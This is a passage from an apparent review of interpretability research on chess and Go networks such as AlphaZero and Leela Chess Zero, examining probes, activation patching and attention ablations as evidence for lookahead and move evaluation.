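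This regression shows what the value output $v$ correlates with, but not where the network computes it or whether it affects the moves. When the network plays without search, nothing uses $v$ to choose moves. The regression also makes the probe results harder to interpret, because Stockfish's material term strongly predicts the value output, yet linear probes recover that term less accurately from later layers. A quantity can therefore stay relevant to an output after a linear probe can no longer recover it well.

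### Why a value probe can succeed

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), a probing study of a different chess network, starts from the principle that if a network understands a concept, some direction in its activations must separate positions with the concept from positions without it. Even if this is true, finding such a direction doesn't show that the network understands the concept. A probe for value can succeed for at least three reasons unrelated to how the network chooses its moves.

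**The information may serve only the value head.** Both of AlphaZero's heads read the last shared layer, so a probe there can't show which head uses the information. A probe inside the policy head partly avoids this problem, because only the policy error trains that head's own weights. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for directions in the network's activations that score positions higher when a Stockfish evaluation term is high than when it is low. On test pairs, the directions were right 76% of the time at the end of the shared body, 75% in the first layer of the value head and 77% in the first layer of the policy head, compared with about 50% for guessing. Information about Stockfish's terms therefore reaches the policy head. But the head's first layer is as large as the layer before it, so it may pass along information that the rest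 of the head ignores.

AlphaZero receives the position as a set of 8×8 grids, with a separate grid for each type of piece belonging to the player to move and to the opponent. The number of pieces on each side can be read directly from these grids, and McGrath and colleagues could predict it from the input and from every layer, even before the network was trained. They therefore report a probe on the input alongside the probes on the layers.

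This control can understate how much information the input contains. The difference in material is a weighted sum over the grids (+9 for each of the player's queens, −9 for each of the opponent's, and so on), so an unrestricted linear probe could compute it exactly from the input. McGrath and colleagues' probe could not, because the sum needs hundreds of nonzero weights and the penalty allows only a few. The difference became predictable only after training, because the network had learned a compact representation of information already in the input.

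The network computes every layer from its input, so no layer can contain information about the position that the input lacks. A rising $r^2$ means that the network has made a quantity easier for a linear probe to read.

A probe that combines 16,384 activations may construct a quantity that the network itself never represents. Even a network with random weights mixes its inputs in thousands of ways, some of which will be useful. McGrath and colleagues guard against this by penalizing the probe's weights and by probing the untrained network, where most scores were low. They also trained probes on random targets, and their journal version reports that these scored zero everywhere.

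A restricted probe can also miss information that the network represents. Suppose a channel becomes active on the enemy queen's square whenever the player can capture the queen. The probe needs a weight on all 64 squares to read this channel fully, but the penalty may leave weights only on the squares where queens are captured most often. The score would then be well below 1 even though the network represents the fact perfectly.

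These controls make it likely that AlphaZero's training produced much of what the probes detect, but they don't show that the network uses it. McGrath and colleagues say that a probe may also be detecting a different quantity that correlates with the intended one, and that the usual remedy is to intervene. Intervening on the position is difficult because chess concepts are entangled. If the enemy queen is shielding its king, for example, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check. They suggest changing the activations instead, but warn that this could push the network into states it never normally reaches, and they did not try it.

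### Comparing probes with play in Hex

Another way to look for evidence that an agent uses a concept is to check whether it plays as if it knew the concept. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde et al., 2022) did this with an AlphaZero agent for Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells and each tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. A basic pattern is the bridge, in which a player has two pieces with two empty cells between them, and filling either cell would connect the pieces. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other.

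Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards for each of nine such patterns. In the boards without the pattern, they moved its pieces to random places so that probes could not detect the pattern by counting pieces. As a control, they scrambled the cells of every board in the same fixed way and trained new probes on the network's activations for the scrambled boards. Scrambling preserves the information but destroys the shapes that matter in Hex. They report each probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of its control.

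The behavioural tests used 100 boards per pattern. On most boards, the opponent attacks the pattern, and the agent wins if it replies correctly and loses otherwise. By the end of training, the agent could use all the helpful patterns to win, and the probes could detect them. The agent did worse with dead cells, which can't affect the result no matter who fills them. It wasted moves on them in 25% of the tests, and the probes detected them less well.

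The agreement shows that the network has information about the patterns and that the agent can handle positions where they matter, but not that the agent uses this information to handle them. Both abilities improve with training, and they could do so for separate reasons. Lovering and colleagues point out that an agent could pass every test by interrupting whichever chain is about to win, without distinguishing one pattern from another. They also did not check whether the agent makes mistakes on the same boards where its network fails to represent the pattern. Even if it does, the reason may be that some boards are harder in both respects.

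The agent's play also began to improve before the probes' accuracy did. Tree search can find the winning reply by trying it out, and the network then learns to imitate the search. For a while, the agent therefore passed tests for patterns that its network barely represented. This makes passing with search on poor evidence that the network's representation is responsible. A better test would be to remove the bridge direction from the activations and check whether the policy head still finds the reply without search.

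When an agent's play doesn't match the probe's results, the mismatch is just as hard to interpret. An agent could recognise dead cells perfectly and still fill them, because doing so does no harm if the game is already decided, and AlphaZero's training doesn't reward quick wins.

### Concept vectors from the search

McGrath and colleagues and Lovering and colleagues looked for concepts that people already had. Schut and colleagues wanted to find new ones, so they started from AlphaZero's own search. In each position, they took the line of play that the search preferred and a line that it rejected, and ran the network on every position along both. They then looked for a direction $v$ that satisfies

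$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every step } t \le T$$

where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations after $t$ steps of the preferred and the rejected line. Among the directions that qualify, they chose the one with the smallest total weight. (As printed, the conditions also admit a vector of zeros, so a working version needs some margin between the two sides.) The lines were 5 or 10 moves deep, and the rejected one had to be clearly worse by the search's own value estimate or number of visits.

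The vector $v$ is meant to measure a property, such as having more active pieces, that led AlphaZero to choose one line over another. But the search favors lines that lead to highly rated positions, so if all the positions compared have the same player to move, a direction that tracks the state value would tend to satisfy the inequalities too. A vector found this way could therefore partly measure value rather than a particular chess idea. The vector also comes from separate runs of the network, so it doesn't show that the network compares the two lines while choosing a move.

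Schut and colleagues then filtered the vectors in two stages. In the first, they kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions, and if training that earlier version on some of the positions improved its play on the others. As a control, they trained the same version on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped it much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second stage removed 27.1% of the remainder, because activations from human games could reconstruct those vectors about as well as activations from AlphaZero's games. Less than 2% of the original vectors survived both stages.

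The last step was to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* that the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 51 new puzzles afterwards. Scores went up for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and went down for 2.

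A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the study measured how well the players learned to predict AlphaZero. All four players studied the concept puzzles, so there was no comparison group that studied unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to expect complex, counterintuitive moves. Neither the grandmaster study nor the student's training changed anything inside AlphaZero. They show that the example positions teach something useful, but not that AlphaZero uses the vectors that researchers selected them with.

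### Amplifying a concept inside AlphaZero

The 2023 version does include an experiment on AlphaZero's own activations, with concepts that people had already labelled. Schut and colleagues took 14 strategic themes, such as open files and knight outposts, from a collection of test puzzles. Each theme has 100 positions with a list of accepted moves. They found a vector $v$ for each theme with the search-line method and changed the activations $z$ of one layer to

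$$\tilde z = (1-\alpha)\,z + \alpha\beta\,\frac{\lVert z \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert}\,v$$

They then let the rest of the network run and checked whether the policy head's top move was on the list. They did this at two layers in the shared body and one in the policy head. Amplifying a theme's vector could help the network solve more of that theme's puzzles, and the gain was largest for the vectors that had best separated preferred from rejected lines on test data.

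This goes beyond a probe, because the intervention changed AlphaZero's choices in a direction that the researchers had specified in advance. But the formula both shrinks the original activations and adds a vector. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the value Schut and colleagues settled on, the original activations shrink by half, while the added vector is only 0.5% as long as they were. Shrinking alone can change the top move, because later layers add constants that don't shrink with the activations. The experiment compares the altered network with the unaltered one, so it doesn't separate the two effects. Shrinking the activations without adding a vector, or while adding a random one, would separate them.

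The link between a vector's quality and its effect is some evidence that the direction matters, since the shrinking is the same for every vector. However, the better vectors also belong to different themes, and so to different puzzles. It would also be useful to amplify the open-file vector on the knight-outpost puzzles. If that helped just as much, the vector would be improving play in general.

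When Schut and colleagues tuned the strength $\beta$ on two of the themes, the score in the policy head fell only slightly between 0.01 and 0.1, from 59.4 to 58.6, then dropped to 47.8 at 1 and 40.3 at 2. Large values of $\beta$ evidently damage the network's play.

Even with better controls, this experiment would not show that AlphaZero chooses moves by their value, because an open file is a feature of the position, not an estimate of the game's result. The intervention also adds one vector for the whole position, whereas ranking moves would require a separate quantity for each move.

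More recent work on Leela, whose network descends from AlphaZero's design, includes some of the missing comparisons. Sandmann and colleagues steered Leela with vectors for Stockfish's concepts and used 50 random vectors as a baseline. Lin and colleagues varied the strength of their interventions by adding from −2 to 2 times a feature's own contribution to the activations, and measured the probability of one move, a queen capture on h7 with check. They tested randomly chosen active features and ten of the 100 features with the most significant effects. The response was still roughly linear at −1, which cancels a feature's contribution.

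That doesn't make these features evaluations, because Lin and colleagues selected them for their effect on the output, not for predicting how well a move will turn out. The features they found for very high and very low predicted value would be more direct targets.

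## Removing and replacing lookahead signals in Leela Chess Zero

The AlphaZero studies probed for properties of a whole position, such as its value or its threats. Jenner and colleagues looked in Leela for a specific future move, the one the player will make on the next turn. They damaged the activations that seemed to represent that move to see how much this worsened Leela's choice of the current move.

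### How Leela scores a move

The network has 15 layers and 109 million weights, and in every layer it keeps a separate set of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares. Squares exchange information through attention heads, 24 in each layer. For each pair of squares, a head computes a number between 0 and 1, called an attention entry, which determines how much information it copies from one square to the other. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, and the whole network has about 1.5 million.

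A move takes a piece from a source square $s$ to a target square $t$. Apart from pawn promotions, the policy head scores it as

$$z_{s \to t} = f(h_s) \cdot g(h_t)$$

where $h_s$ and $h_t$ are the final activations on the two squares, and $f$ and $g$ are small networks. Information on the other 62 squares can affect the score only if an earlier layer copies it to one of these two. Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela would store future moves in the same way, on the squares that those moves involve.

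Leela normally receives earlier positions from the game as well as the current one. Jenner and colleagues trained it further to play without the earlier positions, so that they could alter a board without inventing a history for it. The retrained network was as strong as the original.

### Choosing the puzzles and the altered boards

The experiments started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a principal variation of at least three moves. To remove easy puzzles, Jenner and colleagues used a much weaker network with 390,000 weights and dropped any puzzle where it gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the principal variation. Leela had to give each of those moves at least 50%. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that only one continuation was likely. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained.

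Lookahead should be especially useful in these positions. In a discussion of the work, Jenner said that the same mechanisms seem much less common in random positions.

The weak network also helped choose the second input for activation patching. For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred altered boards by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. It kept a board only if:

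- Leela's probability for the original winning move fell below 10%
- the weak network's log odds for that move fell by no more than 0.2 (from 10% to about 8%, for example)
- Leela's value output did not rate the new position much better for the player.

From these boards, the program chose the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least. The alteration thus spoils the winning move in a way that affects Leela's choice but hardly affects the weak network's. In a post about the paper, Jenner and colleagues write that when they instead patched in activations from an unrelated puzzle, many parts of the network seemed important.

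### Following the effect from h6 to h4 to g6

In the example from the first section, White's knight goes to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4 and mates the king on h8. The altered board differs on h6. A piece there would block the rook's check from h4.

Jenner and colleagues patched activations from the altered board into the run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time. In an early layer, the patch weakened the network's preference for the knight move most on h6, the square where the two inputs differ. In the middle layers, the effect was largest on h4, where the rook will land, and in the late layers it was largest on g6, where the knight lands.

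The early and late results follow from the design of the network. Information about the alteration has to start on h6, and the activations on g6 feed directly into the knight move's score. But the design doesn't require the information to pass through h4, and Jenner and colleagues write that this square's importance surprised them.

The same sequence appears in the averages over all the puzzles. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among the other 61 squares, which exclude the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves, averaged 0.55. This comparison is strict because it uses the most damaging of these squares in each puzzle, while the solution determines the third move's target.

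The effect varies a lot between puzzles, which the averages don't show. Jenner told Filan in *38.3*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that some puzzles show no effect. Where there is an effect, it is often large, and a move's probability can fall from 50% or 60% to 10% or less.

The target square of the opponent's reply did not stand out in the same way. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation. Another possibility is that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the player's move look any worse.

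The experiment shows that Leela needs information stored at the third move's target square to find the first move. It doesn't show that changing the future move leads Leela to choose a different first move to match, because Jenner and colleagues measured only how much probability the correct move lost and didn't measure which moves gained it.

### Cutting the connections between squares

If h4 holds information that Leela uses to score the knight move, some attention head has to copy it towards the squares that determine that score. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of one head at a time, and head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest attention entry was the one that copies information from the third move's target to the first move's target, in this case from h4 to g6.

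They then set only this entry to zero, which stops the head from copying anything between the two squares. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect. This single connection therefore matters a great deal in some puzzles, but in most puzzles the drop was smaller than 1.5, so Leela must often have other ways to find the move.

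Another experiment tested whether Leela computes the consequences of the third move. Some of its attention heads, which Jenner and colleagues call piece-movement heads, connect squares that a particular piece could move between. By inspecting random positions, they found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, out of 360 heads.

If the third move is a rook move to h4, the rook heads could carry information about what a rook on h4 would attack. Jenner and colleagues blocked these heads from copying information from h4 to any square except d4, the rook's current square, so that the network could still represent the rook move itself. They ran the test only on puzzles whose solutions continue beyond the third move. This excludes the knight example, which ends in mate on h4.

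In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking the same heads on a random square, had little effect. This intervention is broader than the one on L12H12 because it cuts many connections in up to 29 heads. Rook heads also have other functions, such as tracking which squares a rook attacks now. The controls make general damage an unlikely explanation, but they don't show exactly what information the heads were carrying.

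### Reading the third move

None of these interventions shows that the activations on h4 represent the rook's move to h4, since another fact about the square could also matter. To test this, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe whose form copies the way L12H12 computes its attention entries. Given the first move's target $t_1$, the probe estimates the probability that each square $y$ is the third move's target:

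$$P(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\left(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1}\right)$$

This leaves out a constant that cancels in the softmax. The probe learns the matrices $U$ and $V$ from 70% of the puzzles. On the rest, it found the right square 92% of the time using the activations after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so training the probe can't by itself explain the higher accuracy.

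The probe can read the third move from the activations, and the patching shows that the activations on that move's target square affect Leela's choice. But patching replaces all 768 activations on the square, while the probe reads only some combinations of them, which may not be the ones that affect the choice. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction often makes Leela play worse, and that other arbitrary changes to the activations do too. Jenner also had no result in which adding vectors from the probe made Leela play a different move.

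### Weaker effects without a capture on the first square

In the knight example, Black takes the knight on g6, so the first two moves land on the same square. This happens in 83% of the selected puzzles but only 47% of the original ones. The weak network probably misses sacrifices more often than other moves, so the filter keeps more of the puzzles that involve them.

All the main effects are weaker in the remaining 17% of puzzles, although most show the same pattern. The exception is head L12H12, where zeroing the other 4,095 entries does more damage than zeroing the single entry from the third target to the first when the first two moves land on different squares. The head may do something else in these puzzles, and it also matters less overall.

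When the first and second moves have the same target square, it is also unclear how to interpret that entry. The information that L12H12 copies to g6 could concern the knight's move there or Black's capture there. In puzzles where the two squares differ, Jenner and colleagues also cut the connection from the third target square to the second, which had an even smaller effect than cutting the connection from the third to the first. This suggests that the information concerns the first move, but the head plays only a small part in the puzzles where this test was possible.

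### The value head as a second measuring instrument

In Appendix C of the paper, Jenner and colleagues repeated the interventions but measured the change in the log odds of a win, according to the value head, instead of the log odds of the correct move. The results were similar. Patching the third move's target square in the middle layers lowered the win estimate, and L12H12 (0.49 log odds on average) and the piece-movement heads again mattered.

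Thus information about the future line affects both what Leela plays and how well it expects to do. Jenner and colleagues expected this, because both outputs read from the same body. But in these experiments the value output is only something they measured. They did not find a value signal inside the network and change it, so Appendix C is no evidence that value influences the move. The damaged line could lower the win estimate and the probability of the move separately:

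$$\text{win estimate} \;\leftarrow\; \text{information about the future line} \;\rightarrow\; \text{move}$$

One result suggests that the win estimate and the choice of move can depend on different heads. Head L14H3, in the final layer, was very important for the win estimate, but L12H12 was by far the most important head for the move. A researcher looking for a value signal could start by changing what L14H3 adds to the activations and checking whether the preferred move stays the same.

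Jenner described an unpublished test to Filan that comes closer to a comparison. In puzzles where two different first moves both led to checkmate, interfering with one move left the win estimate high, while interfering with both lowered it by more than the two separate effects combined. An evaluation that takes the better of two options would do this, because if both are worth 1, the maximum stays at 1 until both are reduced. But a network that detects whether any familiar mating pattern is present would give the same result. The team tried this on only a handful of positions and didn't find a way to test it across many puzzles.

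### Up to seven moves ahead

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to longer lines, using the same network. A line of seven moves contains four by the player and three by the opponent. Cruz grouped the puzzles by which moves land on the same square, because the network seemed to treat these groups differently. In group 112, for example, the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands on a different one, as in the knight puzzle.

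The effect of patching a future move's target depended strongly on the two moves before it:

| Targets of three successive moves | What happens on the board | Effect of patching the last target |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, C | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, then the player moves elsewhere | Strong |
| A, B, C | All three moves go to different squares | Moderate |
| A, C, C | The opponent moves elsewhere and the player captures there | Weak |

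The ordering held for the third and fifth moves, and less clearly for the seventh. In five-move puzzles, patching the fifth move's target had a strong effect in type 11223 but almost none in type 11233.

For the seventh move, Cruz had about 2,200 puzzles. The effects of patching were small and varied between groups, and a probe identified the target only slightly more often than a probe on a random network did. Seven moves is therefore close to the limit of what these methods can detect, and the results are not enough to conclude that Leela usually calculates that far.

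L12H12 again carried information from later squares to earlier ones. Among three-move puzzles, its average effect was largest in group 112, at 0.73 log odds. No single head mattered much in groups 122 and 123. In five-move puzzles of type 11223, L12H12 copied information from the fifth target to both the third and the first. It mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, while L12H17 mattered more in other lines.

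Cruz found that probes could identify the target squares of the opponent's moves, the second and fourth, with high accuracy. Yet patching those squares had little direct effect on Leela's choice of move when they differed from the target squares of the player's own moves. Leela may use the information in a way that patching one square at a time can't reveal, or the choice of first move may not depend on it.

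### Does Leela compare alternatives?

Jenner and colleagues point out in their post that a network could use lookahead without comparing lines. It might follow one promising line and fall back on a safe move if that line turned out badly. Jenner suspected that Leela sometimes compares lines but had only anecdotal evidence.

Cruz tested this on puzzles with two serious candidate moves, A and B. Leela had to give each first move a probability of at least 30%, and the second and third moves of each line at least 70%. The player's four moves across the two lines had to land on different squares, and neither line could end in checkmate. Of about four million Lichess puzzles, 609 qualified, and 267 of these are in the four groups with detailed patching results.

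Patching the target square of B's first move made A more likely, and vice versa. This was almost inevitable, because the activations on that square feed directly into B's score, and when B loses probability, the other moves gain it.

Patching the target of B's third move often made A's first move more likely, and vice versa. Leela therefore uses information about how both lines continue. Cruz also found that L12H12 copies information from the third move to the first separately within each line.

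Leela's probability for move A can rise even when its score for A stays the same. Suppose moves A, B and C have scores of 2, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 47%, 47% and 6%. If an intervention lowers B's score to 1, the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%. A gains 20 percentage points although its score is still 2. The ratio of A's probability to C's doesn't change, so a researcher could use that ratio to check whether damaging line B also affects the network's score for A.

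Even if the lines never interact, Leela could still be evaluating them by computing a separate score for how well each line ends, which the softmax then compares. Cruz's experiment shows that a damaged line becomes less likely, but this would also happen if the network only marked each continuation as working or not working, so it doesn't test whether the scores reflect how well a line ends. A better test would make small changes to the outcome of one line, such as winning a knight, a pawn or nothing, and check whether the line's probability changes with the size of the gain.

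Cruz's evidence supports lookahead along more than one line, but not a ranking of those lines by value. The effects were smaller than with a single line, and in half to two thirds of the puzzles Leela already had a noticeable preference for one of the candidates. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't settle whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

Lin and colleagues found a similar separation between candidate moves in a newer Leela network. For each of the two most likely moves, they listed the 100 features that most affected its probability. On average, the two lists overlapped by 7.05%, or about 13 shared features, compared with 0.17% for random features. The overlap fell to 1.63% in positions where Leela strongly preferred one move. In those positions, removing a feature changed later features on the same move's list far more than those on the other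 move's list (67.1% against 1.8% on average). These results show that much of the computation for the two moves runs in parallel, but not that either set of features estimates how well its move will turn out.

Lin and colleagues also edited a signal about one consequence of a move. In the position with the queen capture on h7, the capture gives checkmate partly because a black knight on g7 stops Black's rook on f7 from defending h7. One feature is active on squares that an enemy rook defends along its rank, including g7 but not h7. When they copied its activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook defended that square too, the probability of the queen capture fell from 28.75% to 9.32%. This is better evidence about what the activation means than removing a signal would be, because the network responded as it should if Black could take the queen. However, the test covers only one position and concerns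 only Black's next reply.

### The objection from multi-move patterns

A commenter on the post by Jenner and colleagues argued that lookahead is not needed to explain any of the original results, because Leela could have learned to recognise patterns spanning several moves. In the knight example, Leela might have learned that moving a knight to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook can reach the h-file.

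At first such a network would mistakenly play the move even when a black bishop on d2 could block the check by retreating to h6, or when a black knight on g2 guarded h4. With enough examples, it would learn these exceptions. Its choice would then depend on whether a rook can reach h4 and whether Black can stop it, so patching h4 would damage that choice just as it does in Leela. According to the commenter, the experiments show that the network has the necessary information, but not how the network obtained it.

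Under this proposal, a lookahead algorithm would generalise better than a network that relies on patterns, because it combines the general skills of predicting a move, working out the resulting position and assessing it. It could find that the bishop blocks the check even if no training game had contained that defence, whereas the pattern-based network would have to learn the exception from examples.

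The same critic later tested Leela on 1,895 composed chess problems, each with a single winning move. Such problems differ from ordinary games and usually require calculation. Leela found the first move in slightly more than half of them. It did better on long mates than on short ones, the opposite of what one would expect if it calculated each line to the end. Its win estimate averaged about 40% on the mates where it found the first move, regardless of their length, and about 30% on the others. When White was far behind in material, the estimate fell towards zero even though White had a forced win and Leela had chosen the right move. The critic concluded that deliberate calculation accounts for little of Leela's success, but accepted that it might contribute occasionally.

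Jenner replied that these problems may be so hard that Leela often finds the first move because it looks natural, without detecting why it wins. The original experiments used the weak network to exclude such cases. Appendix C also showed that the win estimate in the original puzzles depends on the third move's target square. The composed problems therefore suggest that Leela's lookahead fails on some difficult positions, but they can't account for the effects in the positions that Jenner and colleagues studied. Jenner also thought it plausible that lookahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength.

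Jenner answered the broader objection by arguing that pattern recognition and general algorithms lie on a continuum. For example, a network that learns that a bishop can block a rook's check on h4 might apply this only to that square, or it might apply it along the whole h-file, to every rook check, or to attacks on a queen as well as a king. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle, because the same attention heads seem to help in many positions. The commenter replied that broad patterns are still patterns, and that looking ahead means going through the moves to see what happens, even in a combination nobody has seen before.

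Part of this disagreement is about what to call the mechanism. A pattern that checks whether the rook can safely reach h4 counts as lookahead in the sense used here. The patching and ablation results are good evidence for lookahead in this modest sense, but much weaker evidence for a general procedure that can work through unfamiliar lines.

Cruz's results make the general procedure somewhat more plausible. L12H12 responds to the same arrangement of captures whether it spans moves one to three or moves three to five, which would be surprising if Leela had memorised each combination separately. But there are exceptions. In puzzles of type 12334, for example, the head copies information from the third move, although the rule predicts the fifth. A reusable detector for common capture sequences could also explain the regularities.

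To separate the two accounts, the commenter proposed training a network both to choose the best move and to predict whether a position contains a forced mate. The mate-prediction examples would omit one tactical theme that appears in the move examples. A network that looks ahead should still be able to follow the moves it knows and recognise the mate at the end, while one that relies on a learned link between the pattern and the mate should fail.

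Jenner expected a network to pass the test on a narrow theme even without a general algorithm, if the two outputs share most of their computation. The result would therefore be hard to interpret unless the theme was broad, such as all back-rank mates, or the outputs shared little computation. Researchers could test for general lookahead more directly by rewriting the future move inside the network, choosing combinations absent from training, and checking whether the first move changes to fit. It should do so for many such combinations if the network uses general lookahead, but for few if it relies on a collection of learned patterns.

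### How Leela Zero reads ladders in Go

In a study of Go, a network responded to the outcome of a long forced line, though there was no evidence that it followed the moves. Go players capture stones by surrounding them. In a ladder, the attacker threatens to capture on every turn and the defender keeps extending, so the stones zigzag across the board. The defender loses them at the edge unless another of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already lies in the path. People can read a ladder by following the zigzag in their heads.

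Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, studied Leela Zero, a Go program modelled on AlphaZero's predecessor, without its search. Its network has 40 layers, each with 256 channels, and each channel is a grid covering the board. Du made 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether they contained a ladder breaker. The network gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one (both converted from average log probabilities).

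Du then ran the network on the boards without a breaker and patched in activations from the boards with one. Patching only channel 118 in the first five layers produced 79.9% of the full change in log probability, enough to lower the move's probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel produced 15.7%. Information can travel only two points per layer in this network, and in Du's example channel 118 reflects the breaker about as early as it could affect the ladder move.

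Some early activations had to carry the difference between the boards, just as h6 had to matter in the early layers of the chess network. Strikingly, much of the effect passes through one channel, channel 118, which seems to register that a stone lies in a certain direction. It doesn't detect ladders. When Du moved one of the attacker's stones so that there was no longer a ladder, the move probabilities changed completely while the channel stayed nearly the same. Later layers must combine the stone's direction with other information about the position. That would let the network evaluate a simple ladder from the geometry of the board, without representing the dozens of moves needed to play it out.

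## Checking whether the final move follows the lookahead in Leela

Jenner and colleagues ran their patching and ablation experiments only on puzzles that Leela solves. In those puzzles the lookahead and the chosen move agree, so the experiments can't show what happens when other computations favour a different move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann and colleagues studied puzzles that Leela gets wrong even though one of its earlier layers favoured the winning move. In these puzzles the lookahead usually still operates and makes the winning move more likely, but not enough for Leela to choose it.

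### Reading a move from every layer

Leela's policy head normally receives the activations of the last layer. A method called the logit lens gives it the activations of an earlier layer instead, which shows what the network would choose if the remaining layers added nothing. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method for the language model GPT-2 in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The lens can work because each layer adds to the activations it receives, which tends to keep information in a similar format from layer to layer. But a network could rotate its activations at every layer and still compute the same output, and the lens would then produce nonsense.

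Leela needs a modified version, because it rescales its activations after every addition:

$$h_{\text{new}} = \operatorname{Norm}\left(a\,h + F(h)\right)$$

Here $F(h)$ is what the attention heads, or a small network applied to each square, add to the activations $h$. The constant $a$ is about 2.34, and Norm brings the sum to a standard scale. To read a policy after a given layer, Sandmann and colleagues set $F(h)$ to zero in all later layers, keep the rescaling and pass the result to the policy head. They also remove the constants that Norm adds in those layers, but keeping them changes the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. They do not train a separate decoder for each layer, because such decoders learn to reproduce the final output and would hide the disagreements they want to study.

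Leela's layers are numbered from 0 to 14. In a tournament between the policies read from them, the rating rose from 1,117 after layer 11 to 1,356 after layer 12, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the complete network. The last layer therefore makes Leela much stronger overall, even though it turns some correct puzzle answers into wrong ones.

The lens, like a probe, shows what information an activation contains but not which information the model uses. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, points out this limitation.

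### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the winning move is the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. In their main example, Black wins by capturing on f1 with the queen, giving check:

| Policy read after | Queen takes f1 (wins) | Queen takes h2 | Queen to c8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.0% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 0.1% |
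| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Layer 14 (final output) | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% |

The network's preference for the winning move rises sharply at layer 12, which contains L12H12, the head that copies information from the square of a future move to the square of the present one. Its preference for queen takes h2, which simply loses the queen, falls at the same layer. The last two layers shift the network's preference toward quiet moves, and its final choice is a queen retreat that loses.

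However, the winning move already ranked first after layer 0. Several other queen captures also scored well at that point, so the early lead probably reflects a crude preference for captures. A puzzle can therefore count as forgotten under this definition even if no layer computed why the move wins. Only an intervention can show whether the lookahead influenced the final move.

To collect puzzles for such interventions, Sandmann and colleagues filtered the Lichess puzzles using criteria similar to those of Jenner and colleagues. The weak network had to assign a probability below 5% to the winning move and above 70% to the opponent's reply. Leela had to assign more than 50% to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played, so that it was able to find the rest of the line after the first move. The filters left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, and 23,601 solved ones for comparison.

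### Testing for lookahead in the forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect on the winning move's log odds. They counted a puzzle as showing lookahead if this effect was larger than 95% of the effects of patching a random square, and 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles tested met this criterion.

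They then cut the single attention entry through which head L12H12 copies information from the third move's target square to the first move's. In 61.6% of cases, this had a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 entries together. That percentage doesn't measure the size of either effect. The log odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5 in somewhat more than 10% of the puzzles, about as often as in the puzzles that Leela solves.

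In the example, cutting the entry lowers the probability of the queen capture on f1 from 5.8% to 1.0%. The log odds fall by 1.79, which would be enough to take a move from 50% to 14%. Sandmann and colleagues write that the network computes the correct solution but does not use it. Their ablation suggests a weaker claim, because the information from the third move does reach the output and makes the winning move almost six times as likely, though the quiet moves still score higher.

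On the forgotten puzzles, a probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Probes on a network with random weights also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so the positions themselves may explain part of the gap.

These results show that lookahead is present, but not that it caused the winning move to rank first. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues took the 2,068 puzzles in which lookahead was present and the winning move was still the top choice after layer 13. Cutting the L12H12 entry displaced the winning move from the top in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% for cutting all the head's other entries. A similar entry in another head, L13H3, partly makes up for the loss, and cutting both entries raised the figure to 44.4%. The information may also travel by other routes, so they treat these figures as lower bounds. In many of the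 remaining puzzles, the lookahead may have supported a move that would have ranked first without it.

The winning move still ranked first after layer 13 in only 44% of the forgotten puzzles. In the rest, it had already dropped from first place by then, so the last layer can't have caused every failure.

### What the value ratings show

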